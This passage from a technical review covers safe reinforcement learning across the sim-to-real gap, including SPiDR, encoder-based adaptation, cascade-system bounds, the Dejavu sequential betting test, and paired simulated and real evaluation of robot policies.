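In the hardware tests, As and colleagues used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area, and harder collisions had a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands for speed and direction, with a cost of 1 whenever any joint was near the end of its range. They trained policies with five random seeds and evaluated them in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

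SPiDR met the cost limit on both robots. Plain domain randomization met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both real robots. On the car, it also earned less reward than SPiDR, because its faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards.

RAMU followed the commands in 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of them. However, As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings and trained it in a single simulator, as its designers intended. They suggest that the lack of randomization was the main reason for the falls and that combining the two methods might work better. The result is weak evidence against risk measures.

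Two simpler remedies did not keep the cost within the limit on the car task. Lowering the limit during training reduced the real cost but not by enough, and with a limit of zero the training algorithm did not find a policy that met it. In a simulated test, plain domain randomization still exceeded the limit when the range of the throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9.

In a more controlled test, As and colleagues used six simulated tasks. In five, they kept some parameters, such as the length of a walking robot's torso, fixed in all the training simulators and varied them in the test environments. In the sixth, the training simulators used a simple car model without tyre forces, which the test environment included. The training simulators therefore shared errors in all six tasks. SPiDR met the limit in every task, while plain domain randomization met it in none.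 RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on four standard control tasks but exceeded the limit on the car task.

Few extra simulators were needed. On three of the tasks, the policies stayed within the limit whenever n was at least 8. Training took only slightly longer than plain domain randomization for n up to 32.

The hardware trials are too few to rule out rare failures. If a robot completes ten independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With five trials, the upper bound is 45%. Even 50 trials without a failure, ten for each of five seeds, would only show that the average failure rate is below about 6%. A failure that occurs on 2% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in ten trials. Establishing a rate below 1%, the delivery robot's limit, would take about 300 trials without a failure. The trials do show a large difference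 in average cost between SPiDR and plain randomization.

### Identifying the real environment after deployment

SPiDR stays equally cautious however long the robot runs, whereas *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reduces caution as real data arrive. During training in randomized simulators, an encoder network learns to summarize recent transitions in a short list of numbers, z, which describes the current environment. The policy takes z as an input, so it can brake earlier when z indicates a slippery road. After deployment, the encoder updates z from real transitions, so the policy adapts without retraining.

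If the encoder has seen N real transitions, the bound on the policy's cost is

d + L_c ε(N),

where ε(N) is the expected error in z, and L_c limits how much the cost can change with z. The excess shrinks to zero as the encoder identifies the environment.

To offset the excess early on, Han and Feng train the cost estimator to predict the distribution of future costs. At first, the robot judges each action by the upper part of that distribution and adjusts the action if this pessimistic estimate exceeds the limit. As N grows, the estimate includes more of the distribution, until it is close to the ordinary average. The policy is safe if this caution lowers the cost by at least L_c ε(N).

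The guarantee holds only if the real environment belongs to the distribution of training environments and the trained policy is safe in every environment that the encoder identifies correctly. Training does not enforce the second condition directly, since it adjusts a single penalty according to the policy's estimated cost. The theorem also guarantees a safe level of caution only after some minimum number of real transitions, so it does not cover the first steps.

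Han and Feng estimate ε(N), L_c and the effect of caution in simulation, where they can compare the encoder's early guesses with those it makes after processing a lot of data. The theory requires conservative estimates that hold in most environments, but they use medians to simplify the implementation. Medians are too optimistic for about half of the simulated environments.

They tested the method on a navigation task and on a driving task, in which an automated car had to smooth out stop-and-go traffic without getting too close to other cars. The "deployment" was also a simulation, with 64 new environments and ten seeds for each. Some parameters fell outside the training ranges, so the tests were harder than the theorem allows. The average results were:

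| Method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |

The driving rewards varied widely, with standard deviations between 160 and 200. On the navigation task, the method had a cost of 10.1 without its extra caution, so identification accounted for most of the improvement over plain randomization.

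This approach suits hazards that an agent can detect from harmless data. A car can learn about road friction by braking gently. If only crashes distinguish two environments, telling them apart is slow and dangerous. For example, a delivery robot on the fast route would average 1.5 crashes in 300 trips on dry roads and 7.5 on slippery ones. Han and Feng also assume that the environment does not change after deployment, so their method does not currently cover a road that suddenly ices over.

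### When engineers know what the simulator omits

Engineers sometimes simplify a simulator on purpose and know exactly what they have left out. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies systems with two layers, such as a quadrotor drone. The drone's tilt affects how it moves through the air, but its position and velocity do not affect how it rotates. The policy can therefore train in a simple model where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a conventional controller turns the drone towards the commanded tilt, with some delay.

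Here safety means staying inside a safe region for the whole episode, and the policy does so in the simple model with probability at least 1 − δ. On the full system, the probability is at least

1 − δ − L_T (e₀ + βD_T)/(1−α).

The controller's tracking error, the difference between the commanded and actual tilt, starts at e₀. At each step it shrinks by the factor α and grows by at most β times the change in the command. D_T bounds the total change in commands over the episode. L_T bounds how much a tilt error can change the distribution of the drone's next position and velocity, measured in total variation distance.

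The proof adds up the effects of the tracking error over the episode. At each step, the distance between the two models' transitions is at most L_T times the current error, and the sum over all steps is at most the last term of the formula. The probability of any event, including the drone staying safe, differs between the two models by at most that sum.

Suppose that L_T is 2 per radian, β is 0.05, e₀ is zero, δ is 0.025 and the commands change by 0.5 radians in total. If α = 0.5, the drone stays safe with probability at least 87.5%. With a slower controller, at α = 0.8, that guaranteed minimum drops to 72.5%. It also drops as the drone manoeuvres more. At α = 0.5, it falls to zero once the commands have changed by about 4.9 radians in total, which a long flight could easily exceed.

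Engineers can measure a controller's tracking error without flying the dangerous task, which is an advantage over guessing parameter ranges. But the theorem assumes the simple model is exact whenever the drone has the commanded tilt, so it doesn't cover a wrong mass or an unexpected wind.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its goal lay on the edge of the safe region, so any overshoot was a failure. They varied the controller's speed and damping and ran 100 starting conditions for each setting. Failures occurred only with controllers that were both slow and weakly damped, and these also had the largest tracking errors. The other settings had no failures, but 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3% for that setting.

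The experiment supports the link between tracking and safety but doesn't test the formula. The simulated drone's equations contain no random noise, so even a tiny tilt error always leads to a different next state. The total variation distance between the next-state distributions is then 1 however small the error, so no finite L_T exists.

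## Testing a simulator-trained policy on real data before deployment

An engineer can use a simulator to find good policies even without trusting it to show that they are safe. The engineer trains a candidate policy in the simulator, then uses a statistical test on real data to decide whether it may replace the current policy. The data come from the current policy, which is already known to be safe, so the candidate can be tested without being run.

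### Estimating a policy's cost without running it

Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the fast route on 20% of its trips, chosen at random, and a candidate policy would take it on 40%. The operator has records of 10,000 real trips:

| Route | Trips | Crashes | Current share | Candidate's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8,000 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Fast | 2,000 | 30 | 20% | 40% | 2 |

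The current policy has a crash rate of 0.7%, with 40 crashes on the slow route and 30 on the fast route. The candidate would take the fast route twice as often and the slow route three-quarters as often, so each fast-route crash counts as two and each slow-route crash as 0.75. The weighted total is 40 × 0.75 + 30 × 2 = 90, which gives the candidate an estimated crash rate of 0.9% without running it on the robot. This is below the 1% limit.

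This technique is called importance sampling. Each weight is the candidate's probability of taking an action divided by the current policy's probability of taking it. The crash probabilities do not appear in the weights, because a route is equally dangerous whichever policy chose it. The operator needs no model of the roads, only the action probabilities of the two policies. But the current policy must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. If the robot had never used the fast route, the records would contain no data on it to reweight.

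In a task with many steps, the weights multiply. If π is the current policy and π̃ the candidate, the weight at step t is

ρₜ = Πᵢ₌₀ᵗ π̃(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

and the candidate's cost return is

C(π̃) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ cₜ ],

where cₜ is the cost at step t and the expectation is over real episodes of the current policy.

These products can vary enormously. If the robot faced the same choice of routes at every step, the weights would have a mean of 1, but their variance would be about 8 after ten steps and about five billion after a hundred. Almost every episode would then have a weight near zero, and the estimate would depend on extremely rare episodes with huge weights.

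### The original safety test and its weakness

A weighted average is only an estimate, so a deployment decision also needs a confidence bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a deployment rule around such a bound, which they had developed in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They require the reward return to stay above a threshold. For costs, the rule works as follows:

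1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost from the test set.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at most d. Otherwise, keep the current policy.

The split is necessary because each test can pass an unsafe policy with probability up to δ. If the learner tested two policies on the same data and deployed one that passed, the chance of deploying an unsafe one could reach 2δ, and it would grow with each further policy tested.

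The strictest version of the test makes no assumption about how the weighted returns are distributed, so it needs a lot of data. On Mountain Car, a standard problem where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, it produced a safe improvement from 900 episodes, or from 400 with a more careful search for a candidate policy. An approximate version based on resampling the data needed as few as 50 episodes across the experiments. All versions wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car trials, below the 5% limit.

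The guarantee weakens if the operator keeps improving the policy. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. At δ = 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. If the tests were independent and every candidate were unsafe, the probability after 20 rounds would be 64%. The correction does not establish whether this lower figure also holds for the algorithm, whose rounds share training data.

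An operator who checks the result after every new batch of episodes, and stops as soon as the candidate passes, gives an unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck. Reusing old test episodes in later rounds, as Thomas and colleagues did in their experiments to save data, also weakens the test. The outcome of the first test influences which policy runs next and therefore which candidate comes after it. The old episodes are then no longer independent evidence, so their strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

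### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess designed Dejavu, published in November 2026, to keep one guarantee over an unlimited sequence of updates. It starts from a safe baseline policy that is running in the real environment and repeats these steps:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and with a penalty for moving away from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Reweight the costs in the real episodes of the baseline to estimate the candidate's cost.
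3. Compute an upper confidence bound on that cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, deploy the candidate as the new baseline and start collecting new episodes.
5. Otherwise, collect another batch of baseline episodes and check again. If the candidate has not passed when the data budget runs out, refuse it and train another.

The confidence bound works only if no single episode can have an unlimited effect, so Dejavu caps the weights at a value ρ_max. For an episode of H steps, it computes

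X = Σₜ₌₀ᴴ⁻¹ γᵗ min(ρₜ, ρ_max) cₜ.

If costs are at most 1, the steps after H can add at most γᴴ/(1−γ). Dejavu deploys the candidate when

U + γᴴ/(1−γ) ≤ d,

where U is the upper confidence bound on the average of X.

The cap applies to the product of the weights because capping each factor would hide the extra cost that the test should detect. In the robot example, a cap of 1 on each factor would reduce the weight of the fast route from 2 to 1. The estimated crash rate would then be 0.6%, lower than the baseline's own rate, even though the candidate takes that dangerous route twice as often. A higher cap on each factor would reduce this error, but it would have to stay below 1/γ to keep the largest possible value of X from growing exponentially with episode length.

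### A bound that holds at every sample size

Dejavu gets its bound from a betting argument. To test whether the average of X could be as high as some value, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each episode that X will be lower. If Yₙ and m are X in episode n and the value under test, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the capital is

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ (1 + λₙ (m − Yₙ)).

The stake λₙ can depend only on earlier episodes. If the true average is m or higher, the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the operator can therefore rule out an average of m or higher with 95% confidence if the capital reaches 20. A candidate passes when the capital of the gambler betting against an average equal to the limit reaches 1/α.

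The guarantee concerns whether the capital ever reaches the threshold, so it holds for all sample sizes simultaneously. The operator can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

### An error budget for unlimited tests

To cover an unlimited number of tests, Dejavu divides a total error probability α among them. In the simplest scheme, test k gets

α / (k(k+1)).

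With α = 5%, the first three tests get significance levels of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the sum of all the levels never exceeds 5%. Later tests need more episodes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/(the test's level). The hundredth test has a level of about 0.0005% and needs roughly four times as many episodes as a single test at 5%.

Dejavu improves on this scheme by passing the error allowance of a successful test to the next one. If the deployed candidate was safe, its test could not have caused an unsafe deployment, so the allowance is still available. If the candidate was unsafe, the overall guarantee had already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again. In an unbroken run of deployments, each test's significance level settles near 0.65α instead of shrinking to zero.

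When Dejavu refuses a candidate, the baseline stays the same, so it tests the next candidate on the same episodes. To keep these repeated tests valid, Dejavu sets the error levels of all tests on a baseline before collecting that baseline's first episode.

### What the theorem assumes

Under the theorem, the probability of ever deploying a policy whose real cost exceeds the limit is at most α plus the probability that the first policy was unsafe. This bound holds however inaccurate the simulator is and however many candidates the operator tests, provided several conditions are met.

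The first policy must be safe. The operator can establish this from how the policy was built, or by applying the betting bound to real episodes run with that policy.

Real episodes must be independent, start from the same state distribution and follow fixed dynamics. A machine that runs for months without a reset does not produce independent episodes, and wear gradually changes its dynamics. Tangri and Calliess leave both cases to future work.

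The candidate policy must not depend on the data used to test it, so engineers can't use the current baseline's episodes to train it, choose it over other candidates or recalibrate the simulator it is trained in. They can use data from earlier baselines for these purposes.

Finally, costs must be bounded and the weights must never exceed the cap. If a weight exceeds it, the cap lowers X and makes the candidate look safer than it is. Engineers can check for this because the average weight at each step is 1 without the cap. If the average capped weight is 0.9, the cap has removed a tenth of the total weight.

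This condition failed in the method's own experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The average capped weight was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks. Tangri and Calliess prove that the resulting error is at most the discounted sum of the missing weight. If 20% were missing at every step of a long episode with γ = 0.99, the estimate could be up to 20 too low on the first benchmark, where the cost limit was 5. The true bound is lower because less weight is missing early in an episode, when costs count most. The error would also be this large only if costs were concentrated in the episodes that the cap affects.

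### How much real data a test needs

The simulator has no part in the test, so a bad simulator can't make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass any given test. It can only waste real data, by producing candidates that are unsafe or barely safe. What matters is the slack s, the gap between the cost limit and the candidate's real cost, after subtracting the allowance for steps beyond H. The expected number of real episodes before a candidate passes is at least

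2 ln(1/α) × max( (1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of X, Γ is the distance from the limit (less that allowance) to the largest possible value of X, and κ is a constant usually close to 1. The first term in the maximum accounts for ordinary noise in the weighted costs, and the second accounts for the possibility of rare, very large values of X, even if none appear in the data.

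Take γ = 0.99, episodes of 500 steps, a weight cap of 2, costs of at most 1 per step, a cost limit of 25 and a test level of 5%. X can then be as high as 199, the allowance for later steps is 0.66, Γ is 174 and κ is 1.07. If σ is 20, the bounds are:

| Candidate's real cost | Slack | Fewest episodes on average | Enough on average with the best fixed stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0 | 9.3 | 112 | 230 |
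| 19.3 | 5 | 209 | 430 |
| 22.3 | 2 | 570 | 1,240 |
| 23.3 | 1 | 2,250 | 4,900 |
| 23.8 | 0.5 | 9,000 | 19,600 |

The last column is for a gambler who knows the slack and the noise in advance. Dejavu has to estimate its stakes from the data, and the paper does not prove how much this adds.

When the slack is above about 2, the range of X determines how many episodes the test needs, and halving the slack doubles that number. When the slack is smaller, noise determines the number, and halving the slack quadruples it. At a slack of 1, the range alone would require only 1,040 episodes. Even a candidate that never incurs any cost needs 45 episodes to pass, because each cost-free episode raises the gambler's capital by at most 7%.

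The simulation lemma's mismatch bound relates these figures to the simulator's accuracy. Suppose the candidate has a cost of 15 in simulation. If the simulator is exact, the slack is 9.3 and the test needs at least 112 episodes on average. If its transition probabilities are wrong by 0.00084 in the most harmful way, the slack falls to about 1 and the minimum rises to 2,250. Much larger errors may push the real cost over the limit, in which case the test will probably refuse the candidate however much data the operator collects.

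Dejavu does not need a bound on the simulator's error to be safe, but engineers need an estimate of that error to predict the slack in advance. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses samples to derive an error bound for every state and action that holds with a chosen probability.

### Experiments with an artificial reality

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks. In the first, a running robot incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. In the second, a robot navigates around hazards, and in the third, an agent crosses a frozen lake with icy tiles. The "real" environment was also a simulation, with different physical parameters that made the training simulator too optimistic. On the lake, for example, moves succeeded 50% of the time in the training simulator but only 30–40% in the test environment.

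They ran each method with 20 random seeds and allowed a 10% probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy:

| Method | Where candidates come from | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Simulator | Within its error budget on all three | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Randomized simulators | Safe on all three | Lower than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Real data | Safe on all three | Hardly better than the initial policy |
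| CPO | Real environment | Often exceeded the limit | Highest overall |

The comparison with high-confidence policy improvement does not isolate the effect of the better test, because the two methods also trained their policies differently. High-confidence policy improvement made one small policy update from 64 real episodes before each test, while Dejavu trained every candidate for about four million simulated steps. SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement between simulators, used no real data for training. However, Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty for each benchmark on trials in the test environment and did not count those trials as real data.

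Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million real steps per run on the speed benchmark and 8.7 million on the navigation benchmark. At 20 steps per second, a physical robot would need more than five days of continuous operation to take 9.6 million steps. Because the "real" environment was itself simulated, its episodes were automatically independent and its dynamics never changed, so the experiments do not test those assumptions. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a 10% error rate, because even if no run had deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

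### Small steps, long episodes and rare disasters

Importance sampling works only for candidates that resemble the baseline. In a Mountain Car experiment in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a selection rule based on importance sampling could not accept policies that differed much from the baseline, even though most of them were good. The paper subtracts a learned model's predictions, which reduces the noise in the estimate without introducing bias. Tangri and Calliess decided against this for Dejavu because it would triple the range of the statistic, which every test would then have to allow for.

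The restriction becomes severe in long episodes. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 500 steps. If the candidate instead chooses one of them 52% of the time, the final weights typically differ from one another by a factor of more than 2. Dejavu can still make large changes through a series of small ones, but each small change needs its own test and real data.

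Many existing controllers are deterministic, so they provide no data on alternative actions. An engineer would have to add randomness to such a controller and then show that the randomized version is safe before Dejavu could improve on it.

The test limits only the expected cost, so a candidate can pass despite rare disasters. A disaster with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 1,000 adds 0.1 to the expected cost, which hardly matters when the limit is 25. If the baseline has the same disaster rate, there is also an 89% chance that 112 episodes from it contain no disasters.

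Testing a frozen candidate on separate data has spread beyond robotics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models. The main version of its method uses Student's t-test, which is exact only if the average is normally distributed. A stricter alternative avoids that assumption.

### Adding simulated data to real records

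Researchers have also tried to reduce the real data needed by adding simulated data to the estimate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) estimated a new policy's return in a model learned from recorded episodes. This needed less data than importance sampling, but gave up the strict guarantee because errors in the model could bias the result.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for such bias. It generates artificial episodes with a learned model and uses the real records to estimate the error in their returns. One of its methods evaluates a policy for people who start in the same state, such as patients at the same stage of a disease, and the other averages over everyone. In tests on inventory control, robotics, sepsis treatment and hospital records, the intervals for a policy's value contained the true value as often as intended and were at least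 as narrow as those from real data alone. The guarantees are weaker than Dejavu's because they are approximate for finite samples or hold only as the amount of data grows.

### Pairing simulated and real trials

If a failed trial does little harm, engineers can test the candidate policy on the real system and use the simulator to get more information from each trial. Suppose a robot has an average penalty of 12 in 60 real trials. The simulator gives an average of 10 for the same 60 scenarios and 9 for thousands of others drawn in the same way. The simulator therefore seems to be 2 too low, and the 60 scenarios seem slightly harder than usual. The combined estimate is 9 + 2 = 11.

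The benefit depends on the correlation r between real and simulated results in the same scenario. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove that with n paired trials and k additional simulated ones, the best version of this estimate has a variance of

1 − r² k/(k+n)

times that of the real trials alone. With ten times as many additional simulations as pairs, a correlation of 0.9 removes 74% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.5 removes only 23%.

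In their experiments, simulation helped greatly in one case and barely in another. For a self-driving car's distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, real and simulated results were almost perfectly correlated, and 138 paired and 781 simulated trials gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real trials. For a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator reduced the estimate's variance by 0.3%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, partly because training the correction used up some of the pairs. A successor method, *X4Val* (2026), uses a neural network's prediction in place of the simulator's result.

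Lower variance alone does not make a confidence interval valid. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) found that intervals like those of Luo and colleagues can miss the true average too often in small samples, and that adding more simulations can make this worse. They instead apply to the paired data a betting bound that is valid for any number of trials fixed in advance.

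One study tested a robot arm that had to pick up and place toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, 700 additional simulations narrowed the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. This saved over 25% of the hardware work needed to reach that width without a simulator. For a second policy, the correlation was close to zero on the easier starting positions, and the simulator provided no benefit. The correction for simulator error is estimated from the 60 paired trials, so more simulations can't remove its uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

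*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that does not need pairs. It extends the method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which produced only an estimate, to produce a confidence interval. Each simulator in a large collection predicts the average and variance of the real results. Before every real trial, the method combines these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far, and uses the result to set the gambler's stakes. Only real results change the gambler's capital. As in Dejavu, a bad simulator widens the interval but does not invalidate it, and the operator can stop testing at any time.

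In tests on synthetic data and three physical robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods with a coverage guarantee. The advantage was smaller when there were few real trials, at about 32% for up to 30 trials and 10% for up to ten. Some of the "simulators" were lists of plausible averages and variances with no physical model. Three physics simulations of a humanoid robot did about as well as much larger lists of this kind.

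Certificates computed without real trials apply only to the simulator. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, runs trained policies in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks, and computes 90% confidence bounds on their reliability and performance over a grid of conditions.
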